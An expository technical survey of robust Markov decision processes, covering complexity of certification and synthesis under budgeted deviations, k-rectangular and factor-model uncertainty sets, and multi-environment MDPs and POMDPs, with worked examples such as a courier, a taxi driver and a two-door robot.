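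### Real sentences in the counting hierarchy

The usual upper bound for ∃ℝ was PSPACE. In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* listed as an open question whether ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a smaller class. OpenAI proved that it does in a manuscript released on 6 October 2026, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". The result covers sentences about real numbers that alternate between "there exist" and "for all" any fixed number of times.

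The first level of the counting hierarchy is PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of an exponentially large collection of candidates pass a quick test. Each higher level can also use the level below as a subroutine. The hierarchy contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. It is useful for handling real-valued solutions because it can compute a chosen digit of some exponentially long numbers without writing out the rest.

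*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives another proof, which ChatGPT wrote almost entirely. It reduces the question to whether a finite but exponentially large set of complex points contains a suitable real one. For example, to test whether x³ = 1 has real solutions above ½, the method multiplies ½ − r over all three complex solutions r. The product is (½)³ − 1 = −7/8, which can be calculated without solving the equation. The two non-real solutions are complex conjugates, so their factors multiply to a positive number. Only a real solution above ½ contributes a negative factor, so a negative product means that the number of such solutions is odd. An even number of them would give a positive product, just as having none would, so the algorithm guesses a short list of extra conditions that singles out one solution.

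Meiburg's conversations with ChatGPT ended on 29 September, and OpenAI dates its own proof to 4 October. A group of researchers has been working through Meiburg's manuscript, and he reports that the most essential arguments appear correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's October release after four days, with three proofs withdrawn and 14 others repaired. Because the inclusion has two proofs, an error in one is unlikely to overturn it. The exact level is more sensitive to details. OpenAI's proof places ∃ℝ at level 26 and Meiburg's places it at level 4.

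The extension to alternating sentences matters most for robust planning. Finding a memoryless randomised policy for a parametric MDP means deciding whether some action probabilities give a value of at least τ for all allowed parameters. Sentences of this form make up the second level of the real polynomial hierarchy, as defined in *Oracle Separations for ℝPH* (2025). The extension therefore places this kind of synthesis in the counting hierarchy, which also contains certification with any number of parameters. Neither problem can be PSPACE-complete unless the counting hierarchy equals PSPACE.

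The result doesn't provide a faster algorithm, and certification with many parameters is still coNP-hard.

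## Limits on how many states can deviate

A system can have a separate unknown at every state, which is far too many for methods that need a small, fixed number of parameters. If the unknowns are faults, though, it may be reasonable to assume a limit on how many occur. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) models this assumption. Each state s has a nominal model, the best estimate of its transition probabilities and rewards, and a convex set U(s) of alternatives. Nature may replace the nominal model with a member of U(s) in at most D states.

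With D = 0 the model is known exactly, and with D equal to the number of states the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. For values in between, the states are coupled only through the number of deviations, because each deviation in one state leaves nature one fewer to use in the others.

### Rare and unrelated faults

Suppose a model has 1,000 states, and each deviates with probability 0.01, independently of the others. On average 10 states deviate. An s-rectangular set protects against all 1,000 deviating at once, which has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Mannor and colleagues prove that if A is the expected number of deviating states, the actual number is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

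A + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18A/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

For A = 10 and δ = 0.01 this is about 21.3, so a budget of D = 21 covers at least 99 per cent of cases. An exact calculation gives 18. Neither figure requires knowing how likely the alternatives in U(s) are.

The theorem applies only if the faults are independent. If a power cut has probability 0.01 and makes all 1,000 states deviate, the expected number of deviating states is still 10, but a guarantee that holds with probability 0.999 requires D = 1,000.

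### Finding the worst D states

In what Mannor and colleagues call the non-adaptive case, nature is static and the agent never learns which states deviate. They prove that this case is NP-hard by a reduction from Vertex Cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether D points of a network can touch every link. The non-adaptive case stays hard even when each U(s) is a line segment, so nature can only blend the nominal model with one alternative. With general coupled sets, a puzzle can be encoded in the constraints, but here a limit on the number of deviations is enough to make the problem hard.

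A short reduction of this kind turns the network into a building, with a room for each point and a corridor for each link. A robot starts at a random end of a random corridor and succeeds if it completes two moves, each to a random neighbouring room. At most D rooms are faulty. A faulty room traps the robot with probability λ when it tries to leave, and nature picks λ between 0 and 1. The set of possible transition distributions for each room is therefore the line segment from "move to a random neighbour" to "get trapped".

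The robot's first move is equally likely to follow any of the m corridors, and to complete both moves the robot must get out of the rooms at both ends of that corridor. If λ(u) is the trapping probability in room u, the robot succeeds with probability

(1/m) Σ (1 − λ(u))(1 − λ(v))

where the sum runs over all corridors and u and v are the two ends. Raising any λ lowers this or leaves it unchanged, so nature sets λ = 1 in every room it selects. The robust value is then the smallest share of corridors that D faulty rooms can leave untouched. It is 0 if some D rooms touch every corridor and at least 1/m otherwise, so anyone who can certify the robot at level 1/m can also solve Vertex Cover.

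For example, with five rooms in a ring, the robust value is 1 for D = 0, 0.6 for D = 1, 0.2 for D = 2 and 0 for D = 3. It reaches 0 only at D = 3 because three rooms are needed to touch all five corridors. Approximating the robust value is also hard, because an estimate within any fixed factor would still distinguish 0 from 1/m. The robot has no decisions to make, so allowing it to randomise or remember the past makes no difference.

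If D is fixed, certification is easy in theory. For each choice of D states, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, so one can certify the policy against every choice in turn. But with 1,000 states and D = 21, there are about 1.6 × 10⁴³ choices, which is too many to check in practice.

Synthesis can be hard even for D = 2. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any memoryless deterministic policy has a robust value above 0. The proof translates 3-SAT into a model where a fair coin sends the agent down one of two routes. On the first route, the policy picks one literal (a variable or its negation) from each clause to be true. On the second, it picks one literal of each variable to be false. If the picks contradict each other, some literal is picked on both routes.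 Nature can then ruin both by using one deviation to divert the first route to that literal's state and the other to make that state fail. If the picks are consistent, nature can ruin only one route, and the agent succeeds with probability at least ½.

When D is part of the input, Wu and colleagues show that finding a deterministic policy is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice succeeds against every possible reply. In their reduction, the agent's actions select part of a network, and nature then looks for a small vertex cover of that part. Under standard assumptions, no integer program of polynomial size can express a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem.

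### When only the rewards deviate

The problem becomes much easier if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards can deviate. Deviations then don't affect where the agent goes. Let x(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under a given policy, and suppose a deviation lowers the reward there by at most c(s) per visit. The worst deviation at s therefore lowers the policy's value by x(s)c(s), whatever happens at the other states. Sorting these losses and subtracting the D largest from the nominal value gives the policy's worst-case value. In the building, by contrast, a second faulty room at the end of the same corridor did no further damage on that corridor, so the losses couldn't be calculated separately for each room.

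Synthesis takes one more step. The sum of the D largest losses equals

min over t ≥ 0 of [ D·t + Σ max(0, x(s)c(s) − t) ]

For losses of 5, 3 and 2 with D = 2, the minimum is 6 + 2 = 8, reached at t = 3, which equals the sum of the two largest losses, 5 + 3. This expression fits into the linear program for ordinary planning, and the solver chooses t together with the program's usual unknowns, the expected visits for each state and action. Mannor and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever linear functions are easy to minimise over each U(s).

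The resulting policy may have to randomise, as with the two side-by-side gates. Wu and colleagues show that without randomisation the problem is NP-hard even if the process has only two steps and only one reward can fall. Suppose parcels of various sizes arrive at random, the policy assigns each size to one of n depots, and nature closes one depot. The worst-case loss is the largest share of the total load assigned to any one depot, and it can be as low as 1/n only if the sizes divide into n equal loads. Deciding whether such a division exists is a classic NP-hard problem. For this two-step case, Wu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves almost a fifth of the best possible robust value. With more steps and more deviations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction unless P = NP.

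### When the agent sees each deviation

In the adaptive case, nature is dynamic and decides during the run when to deviate. The agent learns after each step whether nature deviated, and both sides know how many deviations remain. D now limits the number of steps in a run at which nature deviates, so a state can deviate on one visit and behave normally on the next.

Let v_t(s, d) be the best value the agent can guarantee from step t onwards, when it is in state s and nature has d deviations left. After the agent picks an action a, nature has two options:

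- **Hold back:** N = Σ p̂(s, a, s′) [r̂(s, a) + v_{t+1}(s′, d)]
- **Deviate:** W = min over (p, r) in U(s) of Σ p(s, a, s′) [r(s, a) + v_{t+1}(s′, d − 1)]

Here p̂ and r̂ are the nominal probabilities and rewards. The dynamic program is

v_t(s, d) = max over a of min(N, W)

with N alone when d = 0, and with all values equal to 0 after the last step. Starting from the end, the computation takes time proportional to T·D·|S|·|A|·(|S| + M), where T is the number of steps, |A| the number of actions and M the time for one minimisation over U(s).

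This works because the pairs (s, d) are the states of a larger MDP in which the uncertainty is independent across states. In the original MDP, the limit on deviations linked the states, since a deviation in one left fewer available in the others. In the larger MDP, d is part of the state, so nature's options at (s, d) after action a depend only on s, d and a, which makes the uncertainty set (s,a)-rectangular. The set for each action is usually not convex, because it is the union of the nominal row and a separate set of deviations, but the robust Bellman equation doesn't require convexity. An optimal policy can therefore be deterministic and needs to remember only d. The same construction works for discounted runs without a last step.

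As an example with D = 1, suppose a courier has to complete two legs, and the score is the probability of completing both. On either leg, the back road succeeds with probability 0.8, whatever nature does. The highway nominally succeeds with probability 0.95, but if nature deviates, this falls to 0.7 on the first leg and 0.4 on the second.

| Situation | Highway | Back road | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
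| Leg 2, no deviation left | 0.95 | 0.8 | highway, 0.95 |
| Leg 2, one deviation left | min(0.95, 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.8 | back road, 0.8 |
| Leg 1, one deviation left | min(0.95 × 0.8, 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.665 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | highway, 0.665 |

The courier starts on the highway. If nature deviates there, the second leg is safe from interference and the courier stays on the highway. Otherwise it switches to the back road. This guarantees 0.665, whereas planning for a deviation on both legs gives 0.64.

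### k-rectangular sets

The number of remaining deviations summarises everything about the past that limits nature's future choices. *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) extended the method to other uncertainty sets for which a short summary is enough. In Grand-Clément's formulation, the run has a fixed number of steps and visits each state at most once. After each step, the agent sees the transition probabilities nature just used. These observations narrow down which probabilities are still possible in unvisited states.

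An uncertainty set U is k-rectangular if, for every group of states, observing the other states can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the group. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because observing some states never rules out anything in the others. A limit of D deviations gives k = D + 1, because the possibilities for the group depend only on how many deviations are left, from 0 to D. For example, with three states and D = 1, observing the first state shows either that at most one of the other two deviates or that neither does.

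Adding the currently remaining set to the state gives an independent problem with at most k|S| states. For each state, remaining set and action, nature may have up to k successor sets to choose from, so a direct implementation can require about k² minimisations for each original state and action. With a deviation limit, there are only two successors, d and d − 1, so the amount of computation grows linearly in D. The method is therefore tractable if k is small and nature's minimisation is easy for each successor set.

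Many coupled sets fail the first condition. In the original two-gate example, observing the first gate's probability leaves only one possibility for the second. That possibility is different for every value of the shared p, so no finite k is enough. A union of l independent sets has a finite k, but it may be as large as 2^l − 1, because the observations may be compatible with any non-empty selection of the l sets. For ten sets, this means up to 1,023 copies of the model.

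Limiting the total size of the deviations leads to a similar problem. In the 2012 paper, Mannor and colleagues count a small shift as only a fraction of a deviation, so the remaining budget can be any real number. They divide the budget into small steps to get an approximate solution.

### Can the agent really see deviations?

Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. The shop can hold 20 items, which it buys for 5 each and sells for 50. On a normal day, the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10. Holding n items costs 2n², and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². A deviation is a rush of 20 customers in one day. Rushes occurred at random with a fixed daily probability, and they simulated 100,000 runs for each of three probabilities.

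The policy performed about as well as the best policy for someone who knows the rush probability when D was close to the expected number of rushes. Planning for no rushes or for one every day did worse. This supports the claim that an intermediate D reduces conservatism, though the conditions were favourable because the rushes were independent, as the theory assumes, and easy to notice.

Even here the agent can miscount deviations. A normal day brings exactly 20 customers with probability about 0.0019, so roughly 17 per cent of 100-day runs contain at least one normal day that looks like a rush. The agent then underestimates how many deviations nature has left. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting every day that looks like a rush as a deviation and allowing nature one or two extra. With two extra, the agent's estimate is too low in only about one run in a thousand.

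Some deviations come with a separate signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, but others are hard to detect. Grand-Clément points out that an agent normally sees only the next state, which proves a deviation only if that state was impossible under the nominal model. When the courier gets through on the highway, for example, it can't tell whether the chance of success was 0.95 or 0.7. If it wrongly concludes that nature has already deviated, it takes the highway again, and nature can reduce its overall chance of success to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If it misses a deviation on the first leg, it succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Both probabilities are below the guaranteed 0.665.

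A courier that can't see deviations can guarantee only 0.64, by taking the back road twice. If nature deviates on the first leg with probability 0.65 and on the second otherwise, no plan, even a randomised one, does better. The adaptive value of 0.665 is therefore not a sound bound for such an agent. In other problems, the adaptive value is far too low. In the ring of five rooms, dynamic nature needs only one deviation to trap the robot, because it can wait to see where the robot starts. The adaptive value for D = 1 is therefore 0, but if nature is static and has to pick the room in advance, the robot can succeed with probability 0.6.

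The larger MDP can still give a sound bound for an agent that cannot observe d. If the agent's policy is fixed and ignores d, and only nature tracks it, then nature faces an ordinary MDP and its best result is easy to compute. If no run visits a state twice, static nature with D faulty states can do no more damage than this. If runs can revisit a state, one permanent fault may take effect many times, so the budget has to count every visit to a faulty state.

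## Uncertainty generated by shared factors

A common cause can also link the uncertainty at many states. For example, a patient's genetics may affect how every stage of a disease responds to treatment, so errors in different transition probabilities tend to be related. Factor models describe such links with a few unknown distributions mixed in known proportions. Certification and synthesis are both easy for these coupled sets only under a condition on the rewards, though the literature often presents both as easy. When the condition holds, the coupling does not improve the guarantee.

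### Mixtures of unknown distributions

Joel Goh and coauthors introduced the model and showed how to certify a policy with it. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, extended it to synthesis. Every row of the transition table has the form

P(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′)

with i running from 1 to r. The factors w₁, …, wᵣ are distributions over next states, and nature chooses them. The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, are never negative and add up to 1 for each state and action.

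Suppose a taxi driver moves between the zones of a city and picks up commuters and visitors. Then uᵢ(s, a) is the known chance that the next passenger is of type i if the driver waits at rank a in zone s. The unknown chance that a type i passenger wants to go to zone s′ is wᵢ(s′). If visitors start going to different zones, trips from every zone change together.

The formula alone can describe any uncertainty set, because each state-action pair can have its own factor and any dependence between rows can be written as dependence between factors. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore also assume that nature picks each wᵢ from its own set Wᵢ, independently of the other factors. They call the resulting uncertainty sets r-rectangular, where r is the number of factors. An (s,a)-rectangular set is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own factor.

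States that share a factor share a whole distribution over next states, which is more restrictive than sharing a parameter. The two gates that open with probabilities p and 1 − p don't fit the model. The first gate leads to the second gate or to failure, and the second leads to the goal or to failure, so a factor used at both could lead only to failure. The unknown p would have to appear in two separate factors, and nature could then choose a different value of p for each.

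### One worst case per factor

Suppose for now that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If v(s′) is the value of the next state, nature wants to minimise

Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) Σ_s′ wᵢ(s′) v(s′)

Since no weight is negative, nature should make each inner sum as small as possible. These sums don't depend on s or a, so the worst distribution for commuters is the same wherever the driver picks them up, and nature never has to do less damage in one state to do more in another.

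Suppose the city has a centre and outskirts, and the driver would rather be in the centre. Commuters go there with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, visitors with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Nature picks 0.3 and 0.6. The next trip then leads to the centre with probability 0.45 where half the passengers are commuters, and with probability 0.36 where 80 per cent are.

Goyal and Grand-Clément's algorithm repeats the update

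v_new(s) = max over a of [ reward(s, a) + γ Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · min over w in Wᵢ of Σ_s′ w(s′) v(s′) ]

Like the operator in the robust Bellman equation, this update is a γ-contraction, so it converges to the best robust value, and a memoryless deterministic policy achieves that value. Each round requires r minimisations instead of one for every state and action. When the policy is fixed, nature's problem is an MDP with only r states, one per factor, so certifying the policy requires tracking only one number per factor. In state i, nature chooses the distribution wᵢ of the agent's next state, and the policy and the weights determine the probability of each factor on the following move.

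Adding a state for each factor also turns the same model into an (s,a)-rectangular one. From state s, action a leads to factor state i with the known probability uᵢ(s, a), and from there the agent moves to s′ with probability wᵢ(s′). Only the factor states have uncertain rows, and nature chooses these rows independently. Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor becomes √γ. All known results for independent uncertainty sets then apply to factor models, as long as the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

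### A test on drug dosages

Goyal and Grand-Clément tested the method on a small medical model in which a patient is in one of five states of health or has died, and a doctor prescribes a low, medium or high dose. They approximated the 18 estimated rows by mixtures of eight factors, using nonnegative matrix factorisation. This technique approximates a table by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. A ninth, fixed factor represents death.

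In the factor set, nature can change each entry of a factor by at most τ. In the comparison set, which is s-rectangular, nature can change each entry of the estimated table by at most τ, independently for each state. Both sets also limit the total change. In the table below, the ordinary policy is optimal for the estimated probabilities, and scores are scaled so that it earns 100 if the estimate is exact.

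| Policy and model | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, worst case in the factor set | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Ordinary policy, worst case in the s-rectangular set | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Best policy for the factor set, worst case in that set | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| Best policy for the s-rectangular set, worst case in that set | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |
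| Best policy for the factor set, estimated model | 100.00 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| Best policy for the s-rectangular set, estimated model | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |

Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that the factor model is less conservative. The ordinary policy has a better worst case under the factor model, but the best achievable guarantee is higher for the s-rectangular set at every τ. So neither set contains the other, and the numbers partly reflect the sets' sizes and shapes.

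They also drew 10,000 random tables whose entries differ from the estimate by at most τ. At τ = 0.05, the factor policy averaged 82.08 on these tables and the s-rectangular policy averaged 74.52. An average over random tables is weak evidence about the worst case, though. The factor policy also has the same scores as the ordinary policy at this τ in the table above, so the two may be the same policy.

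None of these differences come from the coupling itself. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that when rewards depend only on the state and the action, as they do in this experiment, an r-rectangular set gives every memoryless policy the same robust value as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. Even if each row could use its own version of the factors, the same version would be worst for all of them. Planning with that (s,a)-rectangular set would therefore have produced the same guarantees of 50.26, 42.29 and 36.56.

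### Fares that depend on the whole trip

Real taxi fares depend on both ends of a trip. The worst destination for a visitor may then differ between starting zones, but nature must choose one distribution of visitors' destinations for the whole city. The rewriting with factor states also fails, because the fare for arriving in s′ depends on the starting zone s, which the factor state doesn't record. If we add a copy of the factor state for each starting zone, all the copies must use the same wᵢ, so the uncertainty is coupled again.

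Suppose there are two zones and only one type of passenger, who wants to go to zone A with an unknown probability p and to zone B otherwise. A trip pays 1 if it stays within a zone and nothing if it crosses to the other. From the second trip on, the expected fare is

p² + (1 − p)²

which is at least ½. If the rows were independent, nature could send every passenger to the other zone and the driver would earn nothing. Here the coupling does improve the guarantee.

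With more zones, such problems become hard. In his notes of November 2026, Grand-Clément proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether nature can reduce a policy's value to c or below, even when r = 1 and there is only one action. He credits ChatGPT with finding the proof, which is a reduction from the Clique problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another.

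In the taxi example, each point of the network is a zone. A trip between two linked zones pays nothing, and every other trip pays 1, including trips within a zone. Nature may choose any distribution p of destinations. The driver starts at a depot and earns nothing on the first trip. With γ = ½, the later trips have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, so the driver's value is the expected fare of a single trip whose two ends are drawn independently from p.

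Suppose p gives positive probability to two zones that aren't linked. Shifting probability from one to the other changes the expected fare linearly, so nature can reduce one of the two probabilities to 0 without raising the expected fare. Repeating this leaves a group of zones that are all linked to one another, so only trips within a zone pay. If the group has k zones, the probability of such a trip is smallest, at 1/k, when all k are equally likely. The robust value is therefore 1/k for the largest such group, a result known as the Motzkin–Straus theorem. Certifying the driver at level 1/(k − 1) means proving that no k zones are all linked, which is coNP-hard.

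Approximate answers are easier to compute in this family of problems than for general coupled polytopes, where no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed error unless P = NP. To estimate 1/k within ε, an algorithm can search only for linked groups of up to about 1/ε zones, which takes polynomial time for any fixed ε.

Memory can also help when rewards depend on the next state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples with r = 1, the next state is the first of two with unknown probability p, regardless of the current state. At each step, the agent bets on staying or moving. The reward is 1 for a correct bet on moving, 0 for a correct bet on staying, and −1 for a wrong bet. A memoryless policy can guarantee at best an average loss of ⅓ per step. An agent with memory can record the state it reaches after its first step and, after one more step, always bet on ending up in that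 state. Its expected loss per step is then p(1 − p), which is at most ¼.

The condition on the rewards can be relaxed slightly. If the fare is a charge for the pick-up zone plus a surcharge h(s′) for the destination, nature minimises Σ wᵢ(s′)[h(s′) + γv(s′)] for each type of passenger, and this problem is again the same in every zone. Reachability probabilities also have this form, because the only reward is for arriving at the target. A requirement such as "crash with probability at most 0.01" is therefore as easy to certify for an r-rectangular set as for an independent one.

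Goyal and Grand-Clément's theorems are correct as stated because they define the reward as a function of the state and the action. This restriction is easy to miss. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that the literature commonly describes r-rectangular problems as solvable by computing a fixed point, without mentioning the restriction. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists r-rectangularity among the structures that allow efficient computation, without stating any condition. Its costs depend only on the state and the action, so the statement holds there. Unless P = NP, the statement would be false for a taxi problem in which fares depend on the whole trip.

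### Simultaneous solvability

The robust Bellman equation is correct if the same table in U is worst for every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this property simultaneous solvability.

They prove that this property is also necessary. Suppose no table in U attains the equation's value at every state, and let the agent start in a state drawn uniformly at random. Every table then gives a higher value than the equation in at least one state and a lower value in none. The true robust value is therefore strictly higher than the equation's.

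The rewards determine how demanding the property is. If they may depend on the next state, one can choose them so that nature faces any combination of linear objectives, one for each state, as is easiest to see with γ = 0, when only the immediate rewards count. For each combination, a single table must then minimise all the objectives at once, so closed convex sets must be s-rectangular, as the argument about corners showed for polytopes. Sets with curved boundaries may have infinitely many extreme points. For these, Grand-Clément and colleagues use points that are the only minimiser of some objective, because every extreme point is a limit of such points. If the equation also treats the actions of a state separately, the same proof shows that the set must be (s,a)-rectangular.

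If rewards depend only on the state and the action, nature's objectives at different states use the same list v of future values, which makes the requirement much weaker. R-rectangular sets meet it because the worst factors for a given v are the same at every state. Grand-Clément and colleagues found other sets that meet it. In the taxi example, the mix of passengers in each zone could also be uncertain, as long as nature picks it independently for each zone. Nature would first find the worst destinations for each type of passenger and then the worst mix for each zone. In another variant, some states share factors and the others are independent.

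The property fails when a single limit applies to the total error of all factors. The worst-case split of that error between commuters and visitors then depends on the mix of passengers in each zone.

When the equation certifies every memoryless policy correctly, synthesis is also easy. The agent can choose its action in each state independently, so adding a maximum over the agent's choices gives an equation for the best memoryless policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that certification is the main difficulty of robust planning.

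Their theorem is discouraging for anyone who wants a coupled set because independent sets are too pessimistic. The robust Bellman equation always computes the robust value over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains U. Wherever the equation is correct, then, coupling can't raise the guarantee above that value, even if it describes the evidence more faithfully. A better guarantee requires giving up the equation on the original states, and Grand-Clément and colleagues recommend looking for sets that other methods can handle.

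Such sets include those with any fixed number of shared parameters, for which certification is in P, and k-rectangular sets, which allow dynamic programming on a larger set of states.

### Limits on what happens over a whole run

Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, couple the states through data about whole runs. They assume a limited number of recorded runs under an existing reference policy and use these to calculate the averages of chosen features, such as how often a run enters a dangerous zone. The uncertainty set contains all dynamics under which the reference policy would produce the same averages, exactly or within a margin for sampling error. If 3 per cent of recorded runs entered the dangerous zone, the set excludes dynamics that make every route to it hazardous at once.

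These constraints aren't convex in the individual transition probabilities. Tirinzoni and colleagues avoid this by letting nature's choices depend on the whole history. The probabilities of complete sequences of states then form a convex set, and the constraints on the averages are linear in these probabilities. The set still contains the ordinary MDPs that match the data, so its worst case is a sound bound against static nature.

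Nature uses its memory because it has two aims. It wants the new policy to do badly, but it also has to reproduce the recorded averages under the reference policy. Damage is cheapest after histories that are likely under the new policy and unlikely under the reference policy, since it then hardly affects the averages. A single number b between 0 and 1 summarises this:

b = (probability of the agent's actions so far under the new policy) / (the same probability under the new policy + that under the reference policy)

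Adding b to the state makes dynamic programming possible again. An outer optimisation adjusts one multiplier per feature until the averages match.

The number b varies continuously, so in practice the algorithm rounds it to a finite grid. This rounding introduces an error that a safety certificate would have to bound separately. Tirinzoni and colleagues also include an optional entropy term that smooths nature's choices. This term can only lower the reported value, so it doesn't make the bound unsound.

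## A short list of candidate models, and agents that can learn which one is true

Sometimes the uncertainty set is a short list of complete models, such as when several experts have built rival models of the same system. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a treatment that has to work for two groups of patients whom no test can tell apart. The models share their states and actions, and one of them is true for the whole run. Nature is therefore static and only picks a model at the start.

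Certification is coNP-hard for coupled polytopes but easy for a list of models. It only requires evaluating the policy in each model and taking the lowest value, so 20 models require solving 20 systems of linear equations. The same method works for a policy with a small memory, because the contents of the memory can be treated as part of the state. Synthesis is the hard task, because a single policy has to do well in all the models.

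The guarantee covers only the listed models, not the ones between them. Suppose an agent succeeds if two tosses of a coin match, and the list contains two models: one in which the coin always lands heads and one in which it always lands tails. The agent always succeeds in both, but with a fair coin, which is halfway between them, it would succeed only half the time.

### Testing before committing

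Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors and can try only one. In model L the exit is on the left and a trap is on the right, and in model R they are swapped. A lamp flashes once a second. Each flash is green with probability 0.6 in model L and 0.4 in model R, and otherwise red. The robot can watch for as long as it likes, but the state records only the colour of the latest flash.

A memoryless policy that goes left after green and right after red succeeds with probability 0.6 in both models. No memoryless policy can guarantee a higher probability, even if it randomises or sometimes waits, because a single flash changes the odds between the models by a factor of only 1.5.

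A robot with memory can count. If it waits until one colour is ahead by k flashes and then follows that colour, it succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + (2/3)ᵏ)

in both models. This is 0.69 for k = 2 and 0.983 for k = 10, which takes about 48 flashes on average. Larger values of k bring the guarantee as close to 1 as desired, but no policy guarantees exactly 1. If the rows were independent, nature could put a trap behind both doors, and the guarantee would be 0. Raskin and Sankur object to independence for this reason: it ignores what the agent learns during the run.

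Learning takes longer when the models are more similar. If the probability of some event differs by η between two models, 2 ln(1/ε)/η² observations are enough to identify the true one with an error probability of at most ε. For ε = 0.01, this is about 230 observations when η = 0.2 and 23,000 when η = 0.02.

An agent can sometimes identify the true model with certainty. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a deck of 52 cards from which one is missing. The agent may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before it names the missing card. Each new card rules out the model in which that card is missing, so the agent knows which card is missing once it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average. If the deck instead contains one card twice, no draw rules out any model.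 The agent can only compare how often each card comes up, so some risk of error always remains.

### The true model as a hidden state

In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, such as a sensor reading. A list of n models can be written as a single POMDP with n copies of every state, one for each model. The agent sees the state but not which copy it is in, and no transition leads from one model's copies to another's. The true model is therefore a hidden part of the state that never changes.

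The translation changes only how the hidden starting state is chosen. In a POMDP it comes from a known distribution, whereas here nature picks it. With a known distribution, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a list of models, the agent may have to randomise. Without the lamp, a robot that tosses a coin escapes with probability ½ in both models, but one that always picks the same door has a worst-case probability of 0. Because of this difference, Chatterjee and colleagues disagree with van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), who call lists a special case of POMDPs in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*. The difference doesn't matter for goals that the agent must reach with certainty, because a policy that succeeds with probability 1 when the model is drawn at random must also succeed with probability 1 in each model.

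*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) removes the mismatch by letting nature choose the POMDP's starting distribution, and gives exact and approximate algorithms for this version. It also covers lists whose candidate models are themselves partially observed.

POMDPs are hard to plan for because the agent must have an action ready for every possible sequence of observations. For a fixed number of steps, deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, provided the input length grows with the number of steps. For infinite runs, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. With discounting, only the exact problem is undecidable, since cutting the run off after enough steps gives a good approximation. For reachability probabilities, even approximation is undecidable.

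In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove that finite-horizon synthesis remains in PSPACE even for a list of POMDPs. With n models, every policy has n values, one per model, and randomising between policies averages these values. They show that a mixture of at most n deterministic policies always achieves the best guarantee. Their algorithm explores these policies without storing any of them in full, since storing one could take exponential space.

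The undecidability of approximation for POMDPs doesn't carry over to lists of fully observed models. The hidden state in a POMDP can keep changing, so the agent may lose track of it again. With a list, as van der Vegt and colleagues point out, a model stays ruled out once the agent has ruled it out.

| Does some policy … | List of fully observed models | POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| reach a given expected reward in a fixed number of steps? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
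| reach the goal with probability 1? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| reach the goal with probability as close to 1 as desired? | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| reach the goal with probability at least τ, up to an error ε? | NP-hard with two models, solvable in doubly exponential space | undecidable |

EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The second and third questions are in P when the number of models on the list is fixed.

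### Reaching the goal with certainty

Raskin and Sankur gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two models. It depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If a transition occurs that is possible in only one model, the agent knows which model is true and faces an ordinary MDP. Until then, it must stay among states from which it could still win with certainty in either model, so the algorithm removes every action that might lead elsewhere. It then checks whether the agent can still win in each model separately with the remaining actions. If so, the agent alternates between the two winning policies, following each for as many steps as there are states. The policy for the true model has a fixed chance of success in every round, and the other policy cannot lead to a state from which the agent can no longer win.

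With more models, a transition may rule out some and leave several. Van der Vegt and colleagues therefore solve the problem for smaller groups of models first. Each revealing transition removes at least one model, so with n models the recursion is at most n levels deep. An algorithm that recomputes the smaller results each time uses only polynomial space. Storing them is faster, but there can be results for 2ⁿ groups to store, about a million for 20 models.

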